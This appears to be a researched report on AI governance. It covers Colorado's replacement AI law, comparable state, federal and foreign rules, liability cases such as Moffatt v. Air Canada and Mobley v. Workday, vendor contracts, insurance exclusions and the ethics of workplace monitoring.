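Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. In August 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner (2024). In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. By then a task force that Polis had convened was trying to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, and a replacement bill adopted many of its recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats. Polis signed that bill on 14 May 2026, before the old duties were due to start.

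The law that repeals and replaces Colorado's 2024 AI act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so on a strict reading the 2024 duties have been in force since 30 June. The law firm Morrison Foerster, however, treats the old act as one that will never take effect. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended after the xAI suit, so a company that wrote no impact assessment this autumn faces little risk of enforcement.

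### What Colorado will require from January 2027

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology that processes personal data and whose output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It does not cover a tool that only summarises applications for a person to read. It also does not cover a general chatbot if nobody marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions and a usage policy forbids using it for them. The law would presumably cover a company chatbot that a recruiter asks to sort CVs.

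Suppose a supermarket chain uses a CV-ranking program to hire cashiers in Denver. It must clearly notify applicants that it uses the program, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form. If the program materially influences a decision to reject someone, the chain has 30 days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role in it. The letter must also explain the applicant's rights and how to find out the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used. The chain could get much of this information from an AI inventory that records versions.

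If the applicant finds that the file gives the wrong dates for their last job, they can have the dates corrected, but not the score, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores. They can also ask for human review of the decision. The reviewer needs training, the authority to overturn the decision, and enough information to understand what the output is for and what drove it. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and must not default to the program's output. The chain has to keep records that show its compliance for at least three years after each decision.

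The duty to offer human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A chain that receives 40,000 applications a year might argue that rereading the rejected ones isn't reasonable, and the statute alone doesn't settle how many it would have to reread.

Colorado's new law drops the 2024 law's risk programme, impact assessment, and duties to use reasonable care, report discrimination and give the principal reasons for a refusal. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, argued in a release from the Colorado Senate Democrats that people turned away by automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", but the new law requires companies to disclose only the program's role and, on request, the kinds of data it used. An applicant could learn that the program used their employment history without learning that a gap in it led to the refusal.

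The new law is broader in one respect, because it has no exemption for small firms, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, in a comparison for the IAPP. It does exempt hospitals and other health providers under federal health privacy law from most of its requirements, except as employers. Insurers that already comply with Colorado's own rules on algorithms have no further duties in their insurance business. A lender can rely on the refusal letter it sends under federal law if the letter also contains what Colorado requires.

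Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection act. Until 2030 the attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, but they can still sue for discrimination under older laws, and complying with the notice rules is no defence against such a suit. The law also voids contract terms that make a provider or deployer pay for the other's discriminatory use of the technology. The legislature gave the department of law $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee.

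That budget matters more under Colorado's new law than it would have under the 2024 act, which required companies to look for discrimination themselves. Now someone outside the company has to notice it, and rejected applicants cannot tell from their own letters that, for example, a program passes men at twice the rate of women. Supporters of the new law can fairly answer that impact assessments often end up as paperwork, and that a right to correct errors, such as a wrong date, helps actual applicants. A careful company will keep testing for bias because discrimination law still applies, but the new law does not require the testing.

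### The argument over Colorado's rules

The statute leaves much to rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The office published a first draft on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and held a hearing on 26 October. According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, the draft covers what a rejected applicant must be told, who is qualified to do the human review and what records an employer must keep.

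In Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected to several provisions of a revised draft from October, including one on when a program has influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence whenever the decision-maker saw the program's output and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would cover a trained recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. It also argues that companies would lose a reason to have people review decisions.

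The argument has some force, but an employer can rebut the presumption. The draft accepts evidence of independent review, among other things, and only the employer could hold such evidence. Without a presumption, an employer could say that its recruiters always made up their own minds, and no applicant could show otherwise. Recruiters should therefore note their reasons before they look at the ranking, or at least record what else they read.

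The Chamber also opposes a duty to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker, rather than just its category. It wants companies to be able to disclose the data behind a score without disclosing the score. The attorney general's office has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber replied that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to adapt after the final rules are published. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together asked for stronger rules.

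### California and the other states

California's privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only where the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not cover a system if a human knows how to interpret its output, considers that output together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

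The supermarket chain could therefore run the same program in two states and face different legal requirements. If a manager in Los Angeles reads the top 20 applications and chooses among them, California's rules probably do not cover those 20 decisions. In Denver, Colorado's law would cover them because the ranking affected the outcome. Nobody reads the applications below the top 20, so California's rules seem to cover those rejections, much as the EU court's reasoning on credit scores would.

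Where California's rules apply, they require more. The business must explain beforehand how the technology works and what happens to people who refuse it, then offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There is an exception for tools used solely to assess whether someone can do a job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate, and employers will try to use it for many hiring tools. California also requires a risk assessment, a requirement Colorado has just dropped. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to complete it for uses that began before 2026.

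| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties for deployers | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Organisations of any size, for decisions on work, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits | Notice, explanation after a refusal, correction, human review, three years of records | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules | Larger businesses, when technology replaces human judgement in similar fields | Notice, access, opt-out or appeal, risk assessment | Privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
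| California, civil rights rules | Employers with five or more staff | No discrimination through automated tools; four years of records | Civil Rights Department; workers can sue | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Nearly all employers with staff in the state | No AI with a discriminatory effect; notice to employees | Department of Human Rights; workers can sue | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas, HB 149 | Anyone doing business in the state | No use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
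| Connecticut, SB 5 | Employers whose tools are a substantial factor in employment decisions | Notice of the tool, its purpose, and the data and sources it uses | Attorney general for notices; human rights commission and courts for discrimination | 1 October 2027 |

The Illinois and Texas laws took effect on the same day, but Texas requires proof of intent to discriminate and Illinois does not. A hiring program that passes 60% of men and 30% of women, with no good reason for the difference, is a problem in Illinois whatever the employer intended. The same program is probably lawful under the Texas act, because a difference in results is not enough by itself to prove intent. Texas also does not require private employers to notify applicants.

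The Illinois notice duty already applies, but employers do not know exactly how to meet it. The state's Department of Human Rights drafted detailed rules and then postponed them in June 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut borrowed from New York City's law on hiring tools but left out the yearly bias audits. Its legislators also dropped an earlier proposal to make employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. Courts may still consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some incentive to test. One part of the Connecticut law, in force since 1 October 2026, requires employers who file advance notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, as Mills reports.

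### Federal policy

While states were adding rules, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, removed its guidance on hiring software from its website in January 2025. The guidance had warned employers that they could be liable for a tool's disparate impact even if a vendor had designed the tool. Title VII did not change, but employers lost the clearest official account of how it applies to software.

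In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority. The order's rationale is that the threat of such claims pushes employers to discriminate by balancing their hiring by race and sex. Defenders of the doctrine answer that intent is hard to prove even against a manager, and that a program has none, so without disparate impact an applicant may have nothing to allege. The EEOC later moved to close complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, and the consumer finance regulator set out to remove the doctrine from its lending rules.

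The order did not repeal the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue on that basis, and some have sued over hiring software. An employer that stopped testing its tools because federal investigators had lost interest could still be sued.

The administration has also tried to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year halt to state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cited Colorado's as an example of the problem. He also told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous. EPIC has since contested each of these federal moves and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy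 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, though Congress can override one and a court can strike one down.

The most serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would last three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that it applied to state laws on AI development. Under that wording, the duties of an employer that merely uses a hiring tool might well survive.

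Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lawmakers had already grown more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, did not expect them to pass a law quickly. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. A federal law is therefore unlikely to pass in time to spare companies from preparing for Colorado's requirements in January.

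### How banks check their models

American banks have had something close to AI governance since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise banks, published guidance on "model risk". This is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance applied to any quantitative model used for business decisions, including credit scoring, whether or not the model was called AI.

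The guidance separates the people who build and use a model from the people who check it. Each model has an owner in the business who is accountable for its use and performance. The developers document its purpose, data, assumptions and limits. Validators, who had no part in building the model and gain nothing from its approval, then look for faults. They examine whether the theory and data make sense, compare the model with alternatives, and test its predictions against what happened. They need enough expertise to do this and enough standing in the bank to have a model restricted or rejected.

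Banks keep checking a model after they approve it. For example, a credit model might predict that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, when 7% do so within two years. Monitoring should detect the gap well before the two years are up, and the model's owner then has to explain it, adjust the model or stop using it. Banks check models they buy in the same way as far as possible, by asking the vendor for test results and running the model on their own customers. They also plan in case the vendor withdraws the product. Few employers do anything like this with a hiring tool, although the tool may affect more people.

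The supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, though many compliance manuals still cite the old version. The new guidance keeps validation and monitoring but lets banks adjust the effort to a model's importance, and it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents on the ground that they are new and changing fast, so it covers a bank's old scoring model but not a generative chatbot that answers customers. General duties of sound management still apply to the chatbot, and banks that already have validators would be unwise to exclude it from their review.

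### South Korea, the United Kingdom and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the European law at first sight. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in hiring, loan screening, health care and transport. Companies that offer such systems must manage the risks, explain the results as far as technically possible, provide human oversight and keep documents. Companies must also tell customers when a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and label generated content.

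Most of these duties do not apply to what European law calls a deployer. The Korean act covers companies that develop AI and companies that provide products or services with it. An employer that buys a program to rank its job applicants generally counts as a user, with no duties under the act. Applicants must rely instead on Korea's data protection law, which lets them demand an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them and, in some cases, refuse the decision. The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised at least a year without fines.

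Britain has no AI act and has loosened the data protection rule on automated decisions that it inherited from the EU. Since February 2026, a company there has been able to let software alone make a significant decision about someone without consent, a contract or a specific law, unless the decision involves sensitive data. It must still tell the person about the decision, listen to their objections, and provide a human review on request. A supermarket could therefore reject job applicants by software alone in Britain without any of the three grounds it would need in the EU, but it would owe applicants in either place a human review if they asked.

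China regulates companies that use AI mainly through its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. Automated decisions about people must be transparent and fair, and a company may not use them to charge some customers unreasonably different prices. If a decision has a major effect on someone's interests, the person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that software made alone. The company must carry out an impact assessment before it starts and keep the report for at least three years. For serious violations, regulators can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

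## Who is liable when a company's AI causes harm

Most statutes on AI let a regulator fine a company or order it to change. A customer who has lost money, or an applicant who has missed out on a job, usually has to sue under older law. None of the countries covered so far treats an AI system as a legal person, so the claim has to be against a company or an individual, and much of the argument is about which one.

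### How ordinary law divides responsibility

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a supermarket's AI system wrongly clears a recalled cheese for sale and customers fall ill, the supermarket cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the system without a further check. The provider may also be liable if it built the system carelessly, though it will cite any instructions the supermarket ignored in its defence. Courts are more reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is the usual result of a bad AI output.

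The law of misrepresentation applies when someone loses money by reasonably relying on a false statement, so it suits claims over what a chatbot said. Discrimination law can apply even if the company wasn't careless, through the rule on disparate impact. Contract law governs what the AI's provider and the company using it owe each other. Their agreement settles which of them ends up paying, but it generally can't remove the rights of an applicant who never signed it.

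A company is normally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. If a customer-service worker pastes a chatbot's wrong answer into an email, the customer can claim against the company, even if the company had forbidden the chatbot. The worker may also be personally liable, but claimants rarely sue workers because the company is better able to pay. Some statutes do not make individual employees liable. For example, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held in 1993 that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII.

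Product liability law lets injured people claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness. The EU has extended it to software, and the new rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Private individuals can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, but not for a lost job or an unfair refusal of credit. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, so those claims still depend on each country's own law.

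### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. While booking a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that anyone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied six days after the first booking. Air Canada refused, although one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

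*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

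Moffatt then had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and the chatbot's statement was wrong. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, since a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more trustworthy than another. Moffatt also lost money, because they would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would have to pay full fare. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

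Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The case therefore gives little guidance on how much testing would count as reasonable care, or whether a clear disclaimer would have helped. Its reasoning on responsibility is hard to fault, since the company, not the customer, chooses to use a chatbot.

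The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result two weeks later. A business information service used software to collect notices from public registers, and the software attached a notice of impending deletion for lack of assets to the wrong company. The service argued that the process was fully automated, but the court held the service responsible because it had chosen to publish this way.

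In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general alleged that the model did this partly by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested it properly for such effects. Earnest denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true. The case shows that a lender can end up paying over claims of inadequate testing without a trial.

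Contracts can have the same effect. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed in October 2025 to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. The revised report disclosed that the firm had used generative AI.

### Mobley v. Workday

In these cases the claimant sued or complained about the company that used the system, but the most important American case is against the provider, Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards at companies that used Workday's software, and every application failed. According to the complaint, he submitted one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

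Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far concern whether the case can go ahead, on what legal theory and on whose behalf.

Federal discrimination laws cover employment agencies and employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be liable as a legal agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The legal agent here would be Workday itself, not its software. Judges assume at this stage of a case that the facts alleged in the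 complaint are true, so Lin decided only that Workday would be a legal agent if Mobley proved his version.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to consider a provider that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, and employers who buy it without knowing this. The lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. Lin reasoned that if the provider were exempt, apparently nobody would be liable for it.

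The ruling does not make every software firm a legal agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over forty, then sends the rejections with an email program, the makers of that software have taken no part in the decision. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it screened applicants but did not find them. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because the complaint gave no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate, but she let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

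In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which applicants aged forty or over can choose to join. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, estimates that about 1.1 billion applications are involved, though one person may have submitted dozens of them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, stressed that the court's approval of collective treatment was preliminary. A judge first decides whether the claims look similar enough to notify potential members, then examines that similarity more closely once both sides have exchanged evidence.

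Workday objected that each employer used the software differently and that applicants' qualifications varied. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) answered that the applicants' claims shared one question, whether the system had a disparate impact on people over forty. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court treated the shared injury as losing the chance to compete on equal terms, so applicants need not show that they would have been hired.

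Lin has since widened the case. In March 2026 the judge confirmed that the age discrimination law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's civil rights law. Plaintiffs who live elsewhere can bring them too, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday's liability under that law does not depend on its customers' liability. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software inferred illness from signs such as medical leave. But Lin struck out a new claim of bias against Asian Americans, and another that Workday had discriminated in hiring its own staff, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.

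Workday asked for permission to appeal the age-law question immediately, and Lin refused, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). The plaintiffs then asked the court to let them represent wider classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

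Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined the case. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

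The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who need to compare older applicants with younger ones to prove disparate impact. The thousands who joined are all older applicants. The point about the 112 employers is weaker, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. Stronger evidence would show that older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, where the feature was on.

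### Can a software provider be a legal agent?

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The EEOC later withdrew its guidance on hiring software, and many lawyers concluded that claims like Mobley's had lost their support.

Chang argues that the legal-agent theory never needed that support. Congress used the word "agent" in Title VII without defining it. In 1992 the Supreme Court held, in a case about another employment statute, that an undefined term of this kind keeps its common-law meaning, which judges have developed in past cases. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which also leads them to the common-law meaning. The EEOC's 2024 brief in Mobley's favour can still persuade a judge.

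This part of the argument is convincing because Lin's 2024 order relied on the words of the statutes and on earlier cases, and hardly needed the EEOC. Chang is less persuasive in treating agreement between Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers as independent confirmation, because California adopted its rule after Lin's order and the lawyers were pleading a theory the judge had already accepted.

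It is harder to determine whether Workday fits the common-law definition of an agent. A legal agent must act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. An employer cannot see or direct the rules the software uses to rank people. On that view, Workday is an independent contractor and the statute does not cover it. Williams sets out the providers' further argument that, even if they were legal agents, only the employer would be liable.

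Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, change the settings, audit the results and overrule individual rankings. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law, which courts often follow, accepts that someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgement. For example, a client is a lawyer's principal but can't tell the lawyer how to reason. Because Title VII counts an agent as an employer, the provider is directly liable, whether or not the employer is.

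That answers the objection about invisible rules, but the same argument would apply to a spreadsheet maker, since a company can also cancel its spreadsheet subscription or change the settings. Workday differs from the spreadsheet maker in the task that employers hand over, and the control test adds little. The argument is also in some tension with Lin's order, which gave the customers' lack of tight control as one reason for holding Workday liable separately. The two positions are consistent if employers control the software in general but not each decision. No appeals court has ruled on the point in this case.

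Workday, by contrast, objects that its customers control everything. In a 2025 brief, Workday said that customers decide which features to use, can ignore anything the AI produces and can read every application. They can also set simple rules, such as rejecting anyone unwilling to relocate, and the software then sends the rejection immediately. Such a rule could explain an email at 1:50 a.m. without any AI. If the evidence supports this account, Workday looks much more like a company that makes spreadsheet software.

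The cases in between will depend on what recruiters do in practice. Chang would treat a provider as a legal agent if recruiters can reject its recommendations but almost never do. That would include cases where recruiters read only the top of a ranking, which EU law on automated decisions also seems to cover. Someone who publishes a free model that an employer runs itself would not be a legal agent, because nobody has delegated anything to them.

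OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025, *Walters v. OpenAI*. Walters sued after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information about him. The journalist had recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. Chang reads the case as one where the user still made the decision, so responsibility did not move to the provider.

Other applicants have used other laws and sued other defendants. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, applicants argue that a provider's profiles of them are consumer reports they should be able to see (Smith, Gambrell & Russell, *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*). In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, an applicant who alleges racial bias is suing the employer. A ruling against Workday would therefore not protect the companies that use its software. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain likely targets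 and advises them to review what their contracts say about bias testing, indemnities and audits.

### What a supply contract can do

A supermarket chain that buys a CV-ranking program relies on the provider for most of the evidence it would need in a dispute. Its access to that evidence depends on the contract, which the provider usually drafts, so by default the chain may get very little.

An audit right lets the chain, or a specialist it hires, test the program on the chain's own applicants. A provider's promise that it tests for bias is not enough. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had selected it and used the results. The chain should therefore ask for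 a separate test whose results the provider must deliver, with pass rates for men and women and for different age groups. Applicants' lawyers may later demand those results from the chain, so it should act on them promptly, but that risk is a poor reason to go without the test.

Disclosure terms should require the provider to list every AI feature, what it does, whose model it uses and whether it is on by default. The chain also needs its own dated record of which features it used. Under a July 2025 order in the Mobley case, Workday can leave a customer out of the collective only by showing that the customer received no scores or rankings, or never used them to screen anyone. The court has also ordered Workday to produce its customer list.

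A chain's contract with its AI vendor could require 30 days' notice of any update, the test results for both versions, and a right to keep the old version or leave without penalty if the new one does worse. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants over fifty reach the shortlist in February, but only 25 do after an update in March. A chain that knew the date of the update could compare the two months and find the cause.

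An indemnity from the provider can cover the cost of claims by applicants, but providers often exclude claims that arise from the customer's settings or data. If the program is configurable, that exclusion can cover most disputes. The chain should ask for an indemnity for faults in the provider's model and expect to pay for claims over its own discriminatory use, because Colorado's new law will not let it shift that liability to the provider.

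A liability cap limits the total the provider pays, often to the fees for the previous twelve months. Suppose the chain pays $120,000 a year for the program. Applicants sue over a fault in the model, and the chain loses $3 million, of which $2 million goes to the settlement, $700,000 to its lawyers and $300,000 to repeating the affected hiring rounds.

| Contract term | Provider pays | Chain pays |
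|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees on all claims | $120,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Higher cap of five years' fees for discrimination claims | $600,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity for applicants' claims and legal costs only | $2,700,000 | $300,000 |

With the ordinary cap, the chain bears 96% of a loss that the provider caused. A small customer is unlikely to get an uncapped indemnity, and a provider with a few million dollars in the bank could not honour many of them. Asking for a higher cap on discrimination claims is more realistic. Even then, the provider may have a contract with the maker of the underlying model that contains another cap.

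### What insurers did

The chain's insurer may not cover the rest, because in 2025 insurers began to exclude AI from some policies. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley drafted a wider clause for policies that cover directors, professional services and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI by anyone, which could include a supplier.

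The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point. The filings show that insurers wanted the option, but not how many customers lost cover.

Companies need to check each policy separately. Rejected applicants' claims normally fall under employment practices insurance, so an exclusion in the general liability policy would not affect cover for the supermarket's $3 million loss. An AI clause in the employment policy could leave that loss uninsured. When a chatbot misleads a customer, the company is more likely to claim on its professional liability policy, if it has one.

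Other insurers started to sell cover specifically for AI. In spring 2025 Armilla, a Canadian firm, launched a policy through Lloyd's, the London insurance market, with Chaucer among the insurers. It pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool performs worse than the insurer expected at the outset. For example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for a single wrong answer from a chatbot that was still 95% accurate. Under such a policy, Air Canada could have claimed for Moffatt's fare only by showing that its chatbot had got worse, which would have required measuring its accuracy from the start.

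## What ethics asks beyond the law

A company can obey the laws described so far, insure itself against lawsuits and still treat people badly. Many organisations have therefore written ethical principles for AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reports at least 84 such documents from companies, governments and professional bodies.

Most of them say similar things. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent sets, which contained 47 principles between them, and found that five principles covered them all. The first four come from medical ethics, and they added the fifth:

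- beneficence: AI should promote people's well-being and protect the planet;
- non-maleficence: it should not cause harm, for example by invading privacy;
- autonomy: people should choose which decisions to hand to software, and be able to take them back;
- justice: AI should share its benefits fairly and not discriminate unfairly;
- explicability: people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for it.

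The law already covers much of AI ethics. A rejected applicant's right to an explanation puts the principle of explicability into law, and discrimination law enforces part of the principle of justice. Beneficence has the least legal support, since hardly any AI law requires a company to show that a system benefits the people it affects.

The agreement on five words is limited because, as Floridi and Cowls note, the documents use similar terms to mean different things. Justice, for example, can mean shared prosperity, an end to discrimination or the protection of social insurance. All six sets also came from Western democracies or from initiatives with a global scope, so the list may look different elsewhere.

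### Two lawful uses that people dispute

Employers can now track where workers are, how fast they type and their tone with customers, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes a trial in 500 American restaurants of a voice assistant called Patty, which tells staff how to make a dish and warns managers when the drinks run low. It can also detect when staff say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Burger King says it wants to coach teams, not score individuals.

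The United States has few federal limits on monitoring at work, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training*. In Europe, employers may not infer their staff's emotions from their voices. A program that only counts polite words probably falls outside that ban because it infers no emotion. It could still break data protection law, because a practice the AI Act permits may be unlawful under the GDPR, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

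Even if Burger King's headsets are lawful, whether the practice is wrong seems to depend on what managers see and how they use it. Totals for a whole restaurant are much easier to defend than a file on each cashier. Burger King can argue that customers like politeness and that managers have always listened to their staff. But a manager doesn't listen to every sentence of a shift, and a cashier who needs the job can hardly refuse the headset. Word counts also measure kindness poorly, because someone who calms an angry customer without saying "thank you" scores worse than someone who mutters it.

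In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger draws a similar line between acceptable "listening," which is open, combines many people's answers and punishes nobody, and "monitoring," which is often secret and punitive. Granger is a psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells software for collecting employees' opinions. Openness isn't enough, however. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that an app scores Domino's delivery drivers from 1 to 100, and that managers reprimand those who fall below 85. Too many low scores can lock a driver out of the app and so out of the job. The drivers know about the scoring, but say nobody has clearly explained how it works.

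Employers can also change how they use the data. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI, and promised not to use the data in performance reviews, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). By July, a group of 26 employees had alleged in court that Meta chose whom to lay off using productivity scores based partly on keystrokes and email. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, Human Resources Director reports. The allegation is unproven and may not concern the same software. Still, employees can't check such a promise themselves. They would have more reason to trust it if the company stored the data where personnel managers could not open it.

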